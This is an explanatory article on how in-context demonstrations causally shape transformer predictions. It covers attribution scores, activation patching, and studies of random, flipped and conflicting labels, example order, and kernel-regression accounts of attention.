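# How in-context examples causally influence next-token predictions in transformers

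## What it means for an example to influence a prediction

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, given a few lines that pair countries with their capitals, a model will usually continue the pattern for the next country on the list. Each input-output pair in the prompt is called a demonstration, and the new input at the end, which the model must answer, is called the test input. In-context learning became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, and researchers have argued since then about what the demonstrations contribute.

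Because the weights stay fixed, any difference between a model's good and bad answers must come from the prompt. This raises the question of which demonstrations, and which tokens inside them, cause a given prediction. That question can have several correct answers for the same prompt, depending on what "cause" means, so we need to define the term first.

### From prompt to prediction

Take this prompt:

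> France → Paris
> Germany → Berlin
> Japan → Tokyo
> Italy →

A capable model puts most of its probability on "Rome". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If we assume for simplicity that every country, arrow and capital is one token, and ignore the line breaks, the prompt is 11 tokens long. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. It also encodes the token's position in the sequence, either at this step or later, inside attention.

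The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every position there is a running vector, the residual stream, and each component of the model reads from it and adds its own output to it. In the notation of Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, layer $l$ updates position $i$ as follows:

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_k a_{i,k}^l + m_i^l$$

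Here $a_{i,k}^l$ is the output of the $k$-th attention head, and $m_i^l$ is the output of the MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model often used in this research, has 28 layers with 16 heads each.

Only the attention heads move information between positions, a fact on which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build their whole method. The vector at the last arrow starts out as nothing more than an arrow. Whatever it comes to hold about Italy, let alone about France and Paris, must arrive through some head. Each head has learned matrices that compute three vectors from the running vector at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at position $i$, matched against the key at position $j$, sets a weight, and the weights decide how much of each value flows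 in:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

($d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream.)

The sums stop at $j = i$, so no position receives information from later text. The vector at "Tokyo" can hold information about France and Germany, but the vector at "Paris" can hold nothing about Italy. The first pair can therefore influence the answer either directly, through a head at the last arrow that reads "Paris", or indirectly, through later pairs that pick up information from the first and pass it on.

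After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into next-token probabilities, $p(y) = e^{z_y} / \sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}$.

### Influence as a contrast between two runs

A demonstration's influence on a prediction is usually defined counterfactually, by comparing the model's output on the full prompt with its output when the demonstration is removed. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 existing methods of explaining model predictions are based on this idea. Each method is defined by how it removes part of the input, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results. They were writing about ordinary input features, such as a patient's age, but the framework also applies readily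 to demonstrations.

The measured influence of an example depends on how it is removed. Suppose the example is "Germany → Berlin". Deleting it shortens the prompt and shifts every later token, but leaves two pairs that still show the capital task, so the probability of "Rome" should barely fall. Masking blocks all attention to the pair's tokens but leaves the other tokens where they were. Replacing the pair with random words keeps the length roughly constant but breaks the pattern of country, arrow, capital, which may itself lower the probability of "Rome". Replacing it with "Germany → German" keeps the format but adds evidence for a rival task, under which the right answer is "Italian". If the probability of "Rome" then drops, the drop reflects the effect of the new pair as much as the loss of the old one.

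These differences show up in corruption tests that *Watch and Learn* (2026) reports on vision-language models trained to use demonstrations. Shuffling the answers or the images among the demonstrations lowered accuracy by 33 to 52 points, and removing all the demonstrations lowered it by 42 to 63. Models trained with a method called DTAD did worst when the demonstrations showed a different rule. This is worse than having no demonstrations because it misleads a model that has learned to follow its examples. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) note in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that no method of removal has become standard. Their own method gradually reduces the attention to a token.

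Experimenters also choose which behaviour to measure. Most of the formulas below use the probability of the right answer because it is easy to interpret. Many experiments instead use the difference between two logits, such as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Italian". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference partly because measuring probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

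### Scores for parts of the prompt

An attribution score is a number that states how much one part of the prompt contributed to a given prediction. Write $D$ for the set of all $n$ demonstrations and $u(S)$ for the probability of the right answer when the prompt contains only the subset $S$. The leave-one-out effect of demonstration $i$ is

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Measuring the influence of each demonstration by removing it takes one run on the full prompt and one more per demonstration. Removing individual tokens instead takes thousands of runs for a long document. Liaw and colleagues give an algorithm for which the number of runs depends on the tolerated error and not on the length of the prompt, provided the output responds smoothly enough to partial masking.

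The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the players. It averages the contribution of demonstration $i$ over every subset that it could join:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[ u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \big]$$

We get the same number by adding the demonstrations to an empty prompt one at a time, recording the gain when $i$ is added, and averaging over all possible orders. Shapley values always sum to $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$, the total gain from having demonstrations, whereas leave-one-out effects may not. Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating $u$ on every subset, which means 1,024 subsets for ten demonstrations. The order of the demonstrations can also change the output, in which case $u(S)$ is not a single number. *DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) deals with both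 problems by drawing random sequences, adding one demonstration at a time, and averaging the gains. Leave-one-out and Shapley values are both interventions because they measure $u$ by changing the prompt and running the model on it.

Gradient scores avoid those extra prompts. The output is a smooth function of the token embeddings $x_i$, so one backward pass through the model yields the slope $g_i = \nabla_{x_i} p(y \mid X)$ for every token at once. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, compare three scores built on it:

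$$\text{gradient norm: } \|g_i\|_1 \qquad \text{input times gradient: } g_i \cdot x_i$$

$$\text{integrated gradients: } (x_i - x_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i}\, p\big(y \mid X' + t(X - X')\big)\, dt$$

$X'$ is a baseline input, typically all zeros, and a demonstration's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. The gradient norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token helped or hurt the prediction. Input times gradient estimates, to first order, what would happen if the token's embedding shrank to zero. This approximates an intervention, though an odd one, because the zero vector is not a word. Integrated gradients add up slopes along the whole path from baseline to prompt and so come closer to a real contrast, though the points on that path are also artificial inputs. Liaw and colleagues warn that a local slope can underestimate the effect of a deletion. Only experiments can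 show how often these scores identify the right demonstration.

Attention weights take even less computation. Summing $\alpha_{Nj}$ over the tokens $j$ of a demonstration gives the total weight that heads at the last position, $N$, place on it. This sum is purely observational and comes from a single run. A large weight on a value vector that later layers don't use has no effect on the answer. The vector at "Tokyo" may also already contain information from the first two pairs, so the weight on "Tokyo" may partly be a weight on them. Ye and colleagues include attention weights only as a baseline and note that the method has a poor reputation. Direct logit attribution, which multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix ($W_U a_{N,k}^l$) to compute its direct contribution to the logits, is also observational. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show what later components would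 have done without that head.

### Interventions inside the model

Ablation disables a component or a connection. The experimenter overwrites an activation $a$ with a replacement $c$, which may be zero, an average over many prompts or a value from a corrupted prompt, and measures $p(y \mid X) - p(y \mid X;\, a := c)$. The choice of replacement can again affect the result. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well ablating one head at a time finds backup heads in the small model GPT-2. Backup heads take over when another head fails. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, single-head ablation scored 0.60 with zeros as the replacement and 0.75 with averages.

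Patching replaces an activation with the one the model computed on a different prompt. It takes three runs: a clean one, a corrupted one, and a repeat of the corrupted one with a single activation copied in from the clean run. For the capital prompt, Todd and colleagues' version of the corrupted prompt would keep the countries and shuffle the capitals among them. They first average each head's output over many intact prompts for the task, $\bar a$, then insert that average into the run on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ and record how far the right answer $y$ recovers:

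$$\text{effect}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability of $y$ given that prompt. Other experimenters divide by the gap between the clean and the corrupted run, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 a full one.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree, and results can also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts, adding random noise to the subject's embedding produced a clear peak around layer 16, but swapping the subject for a similar one ("The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum") nearly flattened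 the peak. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur in normal use.

Patching every activation in a large model is slow, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient, and save exact patching for the best candidates. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, credits exact patching with "definitive causal claims", which is too strong. A patch shows how one activation affects the output for one pair of prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda state that the result does not extend to other kinds of prompt. A patch may also change the output by activating a pathway that is normally inactive, a risk that *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes from earlier work.

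### Two examples that do the same job

Suppose the right answer has probability 0.2 with no demonstrations and 0.9 with demonstration A, demonstration B, or both. Removing A from the full prompt leaves the probability at 0.9 because B is still there, so the leave-one-out effect of A is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The leave-one-out effect of B is also 0, even though the two demonstrations together raise the probability by 0.7.

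The Shapley value averages each demonstration's contribution over the two possible orders. If A is added first, it contributes 0.7 and B then adds nothing. If B is added first, the contributions swap. Each demonstration's Shapley value is therefore 0.35, and the two values sum to the full 0.7.

Gradients run into the same trouble as leave-one-out. Imagine a dial for each demonstration, running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and let the probability be $0.2 + 0.7(a + b - ab)$, which matches all four cases. The slope in $a$ is $0.7(1 - b)$, and with both dials at 1 it is exactly zero. Integrated gradients fare better, because they start where the slope is steep: along the path on which both dials rise together, $\int_0^1 0.7(1 - t)\,dt = 0.35$. (A real model's output need not follow so convenient a surface.)

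A leave-one-out effect of zero thus means that the prediction did not need this demonstration given the others, not that the demonstration had no influence. If the probability instead reached 0.9 only when A and B were both present, and stayed at 0.2 otherwise, the Shapley values would again be 0.35 each, but the leave-one-out effects would rise from 0 to 0.7. Two interchangeable demonstrations therefore get the same Shapley values as two indispensable ones, and distinguishing the two cases requires the results for the separate subsets. Similarly, when either of two attention heads would suffice, disabling one changes little, although Heimersheim and Nanda report that backup heads tend to compensate only partly, by about 70 per cent in one study.

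This kind of redundancy is probably normal in prompts. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested eight models of up to 40 billion parameters on tasks that the models could recognise, such as naming capitals. One demonstration raised accuracy well above that of an instruction alone, and further ones added little. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) describes the equivalent in training data, where an example's leave-one-out score drops sharply once a similar example is added. It is less clear whether Shapley values are worth the computation they require in practice. Xie and colleagues had GPT-J classify financial news with 16 demonstrations drawn from film reviews. It reached 65.2 per cent accuracy with demonstrations chosen by Shapley value, 59.4 with leave-one-out and 53.2 with a random choice. On a set of yes-or-no questions, though, the Shapley choice scored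 56.8 per cent and the random one 56.2.

### Identifying the task and supplying the answer

The word "Rome" doesn't appear in the capital prompt. The three pairs can show the model that the task is to name capitals, but the fact that Rome is Italy's capital has to come from the weights. In a prompt with the pairs "France → 4", "Italy → 7" and "Japan → 2", followed by "Italy →", knowledge of geography doesn't help. The second pair supplies the answer, and the other two contribute little beyond the format.

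In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) drew a closely related distinction between task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the inputs and labels but not how they are paired, and relies on its training for the rest. In task learning, it learns a new mapping from the pairs. They isolated recognition by giving demonstrations random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols. Learning a mapping is still broader than finding an answer in the prompt. If "1" stands for a favourable film review, the model must apply that to a review unlike any it has seen, and it may need several demonstrations to infer the rule.

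Zhao and colleagues separated the two roles by including the test input itself among the demonstrations with a wrong label. On tasks the models did not recognise, such as sorting questions by type, the models mostly repeated the wrong label, and the largest ones almost always did. On tasks they did recognise, the wrong label lowered accuracy but did not fully override what the models knew.

The choice of replacement can also separate an example's role as evidence about the task from its role as a source of the answer. Deleting the demonstration "Italy → Rome" from a prompt removes both the answer and some evidence about the task, while replacing it with "Spain → Madrid" removes only the answer.

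The two main explanations of in-context learning, kernel regression and induction heads, explain some of these roles better than others. In kernel regression, the prediction is a vote among the demonstrations' answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the test input. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token or pattern and promote whatever followed it. Both explanations readily account for the "7" in the prompt with numbers, but in their plain form neither accounts for "Rome". A weighted vote among Paris, Berlin and Tokyo cannot produce it, and there is no earlier "Italy" for an induction head to match.

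## Changing, removing and reordering the examples

The most direct way to find out what demonstrations contribute is to change them and compare the model's answers. Researchers have changed the labels, replaced some demonstrations and shuffled their order, mostly without looking inside the model. The results seem to conflict, because random labels sometimes barely lower accuracy, yet a single wrong example can lower it drastically. Much of the conflict disappears once we account for whether the model could already do the task and how many prompts the experimenters averaged over.

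### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) began the debate. It gave models 16 demonstrations of a task such as sentiment analysis, with every label drawn at random from the task's possible labels. Performance was only 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels, and still well above performance with no demonstrations.

The 12 models tested were six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each used in two ways. With the direct method, the model predicts the label from the input. With the channel method, it estimates how probable the input would be under each label and picks the label that makes the input most probable. The tests covered 26 datasets, but the two largest models were tested on only six of them. Random labels lowered performance by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

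With two possible labels, about eight of the 16 demonstrations stay correct by chance when labels are assigned at random, so Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations whose labels were all wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and task type that they report, these demonstrations kept at least 92 per cent of the benefit of correct ones. The exception was GPT-J on classification, where performance dropped by nearly 10 per cent.

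If the pairing of inputs and labels contributed so little, something else in the demonstrations had to be helping. Min and colleagues changed the other parts one at a time:

- **Inputs.** Sentences from an unrelated corpus, put in place of the real inputs, lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most settings.
- **Label words.** Random English words in place of the task's labels cost 5 to 16 points with the direct method but at most 2 with the channel method, which never has to produce a label.
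- **Format.** Demonstrations without any labels were overall no better than no demonstrations.

Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels are available and how the text and labels are laid out. This is close to what Pan and colleagues later called task recognition. A model that can already classify film reviews by sentiment needs only to see the words "positive" and "negative" in the right place.

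### When correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that averaging over datasets had hidden large differences between them. On a dataset of hate speech, they found that GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. They then corrupted a growing share of the labels on 17 datasets and fitted a straight line to the results:

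$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Here $y$ is accuracy and $s$ is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels. The slope $\beta_1$ averaged 0.309, so going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points. On individual datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with the highest value again for hate speech.

Some of that sensitivity may come from label frequency. Corrupting labels in an imbalanced dataset also changes how often each label appears in the prompt, and models tend to favour frequent labels. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the demonstrations on such datasets, the slope fell but was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX. They also found that slopes near zero came mostly from tasks on which the models did little better than guessing, so corrupted labels could not lower accuracy much. The channel method, which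 Min and colleagues used for many of their main results, also lowered the slope.

Accuracy can also hide the effect of changing labels. If the probability of the right label falls from 0.95 to 0.60, accuracy doesn't change, because the right label is still the most probable. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore recorded probabilities, at every number of demonstrations that fitted in the prompt. Whenever a model given correct labels did better than guessing, replacing them with random labels almost always made its probabilities significantly worse. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on film reviews, the average log-likelihood of the right label fell by 0.51, which multiplies a typical probability by about 0.6. On the same task, the log-likelihood fell for all the Falcon models, but accuracy dropped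 sizeably only for the 40-billion-parameter one.

Kossen and colleagues think Min and colleagues missed these effects because they measured only accuracy-type scores, used at most 16 demonstrations, tested just one model above 20 billion parameters, and included tasks that the models could hardly do. They also asked models to decide which of two co-authors had written a private message, a task that no model could have seen in training. Nearly all the models beat chance, which they could have done only by using the labels.

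Random labels only add noise, whereas flipped labels give the model a consistent alternative rule. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels in six two-way tasks, for example by labelling positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive", with 16 demonstrations per class. A model that follows these demonstrations should score far below 50 per cent against the true labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent to 22.5, while that of small models hardly changed. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31 per cent, but versions fine-tuned to follow instructions never fell below chance.

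Wei and colleagues concluded that large models can override what they learned in training but small ones cannot. Kossen and colleagues dispute both parts of this conclusion. In their tests, flipped labels also affected smaller models' predictions, and even large models predicted flipped labels less confidently than normal ones, however many demonstrations the prompt contained.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight newer models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and argues that models of this size cannot flip their labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5 per cent of film reviews correctly after eight normal demonstrations and 47.4 per cent after eight flipped ones. The flipped labels lowered its accuracy by 45 points, to roughly chance, so they affected the model but did not make it adopt the new rule. The prompts also contained an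 ordinary instruction to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, which contradicted the flipped demonstrations, and they included only eight demonstrations, compared with Wei and colleagues' 32. A prompt with more demonstrations and no such instruction might have produced more flipping.

The set of labels used in the demonstrations can strongly affect predictions even when no label is wrong. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters to tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", accuracy on dog descriptions was 12 per cent or less, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the labels were balanced. Liu scored only the dog descriptions, so a model that always answered "cat" would score zero, rather than the 50 per cent it would get on a balanced test. Demonstrations labelled with a mixture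 of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", put 42 to 67 per cent of the probability on those words and less than 0.2 per cent on "dog". Liu takes this as evidence that models treat the labels in the demonstrations as the full list of permitted answers. This interpretation fits Min and colleagues' finding about label words, and it explains why random labels can be harmless, since they usually still include every permitted answer.

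### Estimating the influence of each demonstration

None of these experiments gives a score to an individual demonstration. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, do so by sampling many prompts. They start from a pool of 400 labelled examples and proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random subset $S_i$ of $k$ examples from the pool and use it as the demonstrations.
2. Run the model on 200 validation questions with that prompt and record its accuracy, $f(S_i)$.
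3. Repeat this for $M$ subsets, until each example has appeared in about 30 prompts or more.
4. For each example $x_j$, subtract the average accuracy of the prompts without it from the average accuracy of the prompts with it.

The result is the example's in-context influence:

$$\mathcal{I}(x_j) = \frac{1}{N_j} \sum_{S_i \ni x_j} f(S_i) - \frac{1}{M - N_j} \sum_{S_i \not\ni x_j} f(S_i)$$

where $N_j$ is the number of prompts that contain $x_j$. If prompts with an example average 61 per cent and prompts without it 60 per cent, its influence is 0.01. Like a Shapley value, the score averages over many sets of companions. But every prompt has the same length, so leaving one example out always means putting another in. The influence therefore compares an example with a typical replacement, and not with an empty slot as in a leave-one-out test.

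To check the scores, Nguyen and Wong sorted the pool by influence, built prompts from the top fifth and the bottom fifth, and compared accuracy on new questions. They list 36 gaps in accuracy, covering four models and nine tasks. The largest was 16.3 points, for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The median was about 2 points, and in six cases the bottom fifth did better than the top fifth. Influence scores can thus identify examples that strongly affect accuracy, but on many tasks either the choice of examples made little difference or the scores failed to identify the ones that mattered.

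An example's influence is hard to guess from its text. On one task studied closely, influence did not correlate with an example's length, its similarity to the test data or how predictable it was to the model. The best and worst examples were rarely the same for models from different families. Some harmful examples had wrong labels or read unnaturally, such as a question-answer pair stating that single-cell organisms can put an animal in the "emergency room".

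In a case study of recency bias, the tendency to rely more on later examples, Nguyen and Wong measured each example's influence separately at each position in the prompt. They ran the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model on all 24 orders of four-example prompts from a textual inference task. The size of the influences grew by about 2 points from the first position to the last, and their spread also grew. The same example could help or hurt more when it came just before the test input.

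Kossen and colleagues found a recency effect for labelling rules. They showed models a run of examples with normal labels followed by an equally long run with flipped labels, or the reverse. By the end, the models had seen equally many examples of each rule, but their predictions favoured the more recent one.

### The order of the examples

The order of the examples alone can decide whether a prompt works. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four labelled film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some orders gave more than 85 per cent accuracy and others about 50, the same as guessing. With the bad orders, the models usually gave nearly all the test reviews the same label. Correcting for this preference raised accuracy, but large differences between orders remained.

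Lu and colleagues found no pattern in the orders that worked well. One order gave 88.7 per cent accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6 per cent with the next size down. The rankings of the 24 orders for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of just 0.05. For the largest GPT-3, accuracy varied little across orders on film reviews, but still varied widely on classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

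Kernel regression in its plain form can't explain order effects. It predicts by a weighted vote of the examples, which is a sum and so doesn't depend on their order. To explain order effects, the account would have to let an example's weight, or the model's representation of it, depend on the example's position.

More recent measurements show smaller effects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, built ten sets of demonstrations for each task and put each set in ten orders, using open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 points across orders of the same set and 2.25 points across sets in the same order. Order therefore matters nearly as much as the choice of examples, but neither has a very large effect on average accuracy. These figures are not directly comparable with Lu and colleagues' extremes, since a standard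 deviation is much smaller than the gap between the best and worst of 24 orders, and the prompts held 8 to 28 demonstrations instead of four. Li and colleagues could find a good order for a task by testing candidates on labelled data, but when they used the best order from one set of mathematics problems on another, it did no better than an average random order.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that on reasoning tasks, where each demonstration includes a worked solution, the spread in results across five random orders grows as demonstrations are added, while on classification tasks it stays low.

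### One wrong example among several

In most of the experiments so far, the model could do the task to some extent without demonstrations. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, chose two tasks for which it could not. In the first, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model must work out which. A prompt might contain these lines:

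> 8 ? 6 = 14
> 3 ? 5 = 8
> 7 ? 2 = 5
> 9 ? 4 = 13
> 6 ? 3 =

Three of the four demonstrations show addition, and the one in third position is corrupted to show subtraction. For the query, addition gives 9 and subtraction gives 3. In the second task, invented words stand for colours and objects, so "zandolex" might mean "purple" in three demonstrations and "blue" in one. Without demonstrations, the four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models in the study scored 32 to 42 per cent on the first task, close to the one in three expected from guessing the operator, and 3 to 8 per cent on the second. With four correct demonstrations, they scored 82 to 99 per cent.

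Corrupting a single demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, even though the prompts included an instruction to think step by step before answering. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight demonstrations were correct, and the size of the drop depended on the position of the corrupted one.

Among the arithmetic answers that changed from right to wrong, 81 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 71 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B followed the corrupted operator. If the models had picked one of the two wrong operators at random, the figure would be about half. The minority example thus supplied a rule that the models applied.

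Jiao and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to detect each operator. With one corrupted demonstration, they could detect both the correct and the corrupted operator from the early and middle layers on, but strong predictions of either operator appeared only in late layers. This suggested that the model first encodes the conflicting evidence and then selects an answer, and they searched for attention heads involved in each stage.

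They call the first kind vulnerability heads. Such a head pays a lot of attention to a demonstration and changes its output sharply when that demonstration is corrupted. For a demonstration at position $p$, the score is

$$A^{(p)} \times \frac{\lVert o_{\text{corrupt}} - o_{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

where $A^{(p)}$ is the average attention from the end of the prompt to the demonstration's tokens, and $o$ is the head's output. High scores cluster in early and middle layers. The second kind, susceptible heads, sit mostly in late layers. Jiao and colleagues found them by direct logit attribution: when one demonstration is corrupted, these heads show the largest drop in their preference for the correct rule over the corrupted one.

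Both scores only describe what the heads do, so the causal test was to mask the top five, eight or ten heads and rerun the corrupted arithmetic prompts. Masking eight vulnerability heads in Llama-3.2-3B improved accuracy by 11.1 per cent, and masking five susceptible heads in Qwen3-0.6B improved it by 10.3 per cent. These gains are relative, so a 10 per cent gain would raise an accuracy of 60 per cent to 66. They are the gains of "over 10%" in the abstract, and the only two above 10 per cent among 24 combinations of model, head type and number of heads. The median gain was about 2 per cent, and Qwen3-4B never gained more than that. Masking random heads slightly reduced accuracy every time, so the selected heads probably do contribute to the damage from corrupted examples. But most of that damage must come from elsewhere, or from heads that can do the same job as the masked ones.

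Susceptible heads may have a similar function in different tasks. In Qwen3-4B, the arithmetic and invented-word tasks shared ten of their top 20 susceptible heads, but only four of their top 20 vulnerability heads. Masking the susceptible heads found with invented words also improved arithmetic performance, by an average of 3.8 per cent across the models.

Min and colleagues could corrupt every label with little loss of performance, while Jiao and colleagues greatly reduced performance by corrupting just one. The difference is largely due to what the models had already learned. A wrong label on a film review competes with everything a model learned about reviews in training, but in the arithmetic task, the prompt contains the only evidence about the question mark.

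### Large effects behind small averages

An influence score averages over the other demonstrations in the prompt, their order and the test inputs. Large effects can cancel out in each of these averages.

Test inputs are the simplest case. Suppose that adding one favourable review to a prompt raises the probability of "positive" by 0.2 for every new review. This helps on favourable reviews and hurts on unfavourable ones. If the test set contains equal numbers of both, the average change in the probability of the right answer is

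$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.2) = 0$$

although the demonstration moved every single prediction.

Accuracy can likewise stay the same while many answers change, as when 25 of 100 answers go from right to wrong and another 25 go from wrong to right. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, report that moving an unchanged block of demonstrations from the start of a prompt to the end can flip almost half of a model's predictions. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) tested individual inputs with eight random orders and found that a very high proportion were sensitive to order for Llama-3.2-3B. In Li and colleagues' tests, where average accuracy varied by 2 points, far more than 2% of the answers could have changed.

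An example's effect depends on the other demonstrations in the prompt. In Liu's experiment, Qwen3-8B got 42 per cent of dog descriptions right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were. The one remaining "dog" label therefore raised accuracy by 42 percentage points. In a prompt with several "dog" labels, changing one of them would probably matter much less. Random prompts mostly have this more balanced mix of labels, so averaging the example's effect over them would give it a small score. Schoch and Ji, in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, likewise find that whether one demonstration works better than none depends heavily on which demonstration is used.

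Nguyen and Wong's average influence scores can be very small. One of the harmful examples they single out, a mislabelled question about the word "tea", had an influence of −0.007, less than one percentage point of accuracy. In a later version of the paper, they therefore estimate influence separately for each test input. They replace accuracy with a margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer, and fit a linear model that predicts this margin from which examples are in the prompt. Then they add the examples with the highest or lowest scores, one at a time, until the answer flips.

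Nguyen and Wong could flip Mistral-7B's answer on more than 63 per cent of test inputs in a news-classification task, using fewer than eight examples. Up to a quarter of answers flipped even on TriviaQA, where the model has to recall facts from training and the examples rarely contain them. These prompts are not typical, because the examples were picked from a pool of 1,500 for their effect on one input. But the results show that a few examples can decide an individual answer even on tasks where the average example hardly matters.

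## Rebuilding predictions from attention weights with kernel regression

A demonstration might determine one answer and hardly affect another because it counts for more when it resembles the test input. Kernel regression, a statistical method from the 1960s, weights examples this way, and an attention head computes something very similar. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* that language models learn from demonstrations by a form of kernel regression. Their main experiment tries to rebuild a model's answers from its attention weights.

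### A vote weighted by similarity

Given demonstrations with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$, kernel regression predicts the output for a new input $x$ as

$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{K(x, x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n K(x, x_j)}$$

The kernel $K$ is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1.

Suppose the demonstrations are three film reviews. Review A is favourable ($y = 1$), while B and C are unfavourable ($y = 0$). If the new review has a similarity of 6 to A, 3 to B and 1 to C, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

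$$\hat y = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.6$$

This is above one half, so the prediction is "positive", although most of the demonstrations are negative. With more than two labels, the method adds up the weights of each label's demonstrations and predicts the label with the largest total.

Softmax attention is the formula above with $K(q, k) = \exp(q \cdot k / \sqrt{d_k})$ and with value vectors in place of the outputs. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) calls this equivalence well established. In the example, exponentiating matching scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 between the query and the three keys would give the similarities 6, 3 and 1.

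A head can carry out the vote only if its keys describe the demonstrations' inputs and its values contain their labels. The vector at the label token can supply both, because the label comes after the review and its vector can also hold information about the review. Ordinary training doesn't force a model to arrange its keys and values this way, so experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

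### What the theorem proves

Han and colleagues begin with a theorem about an ideal Bayesian predictor, which weighs every task that could have produced the prompt. They assume that text comes from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from one token to the next and each state produces tokens with fixed probabilities. Each task $\theta$ has its own starting state, and each demonstration is a separate piece of text that starts from that state.

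For any input $x$, a matrix $T_x$ describes how reading $x$ redistributes probability among the hidden states. The distribution of the next token is $p^\top T_x B$, where $p$ holds the probabilities of the starting states and $B$ the probabilities with which states produce tokens. $T_x$ therefore contains everything about $x$ that matters for what follows it. The kernel compares these matrices:

$$K(x, x') = \text{vec}(T_x)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \text{vec}(T_{x'})$$

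where vec writes a matrix out as one long vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of those vectors in the pretraining text. Two reviews without a word in common can be similar under this kernel if they make the same continuations likely.

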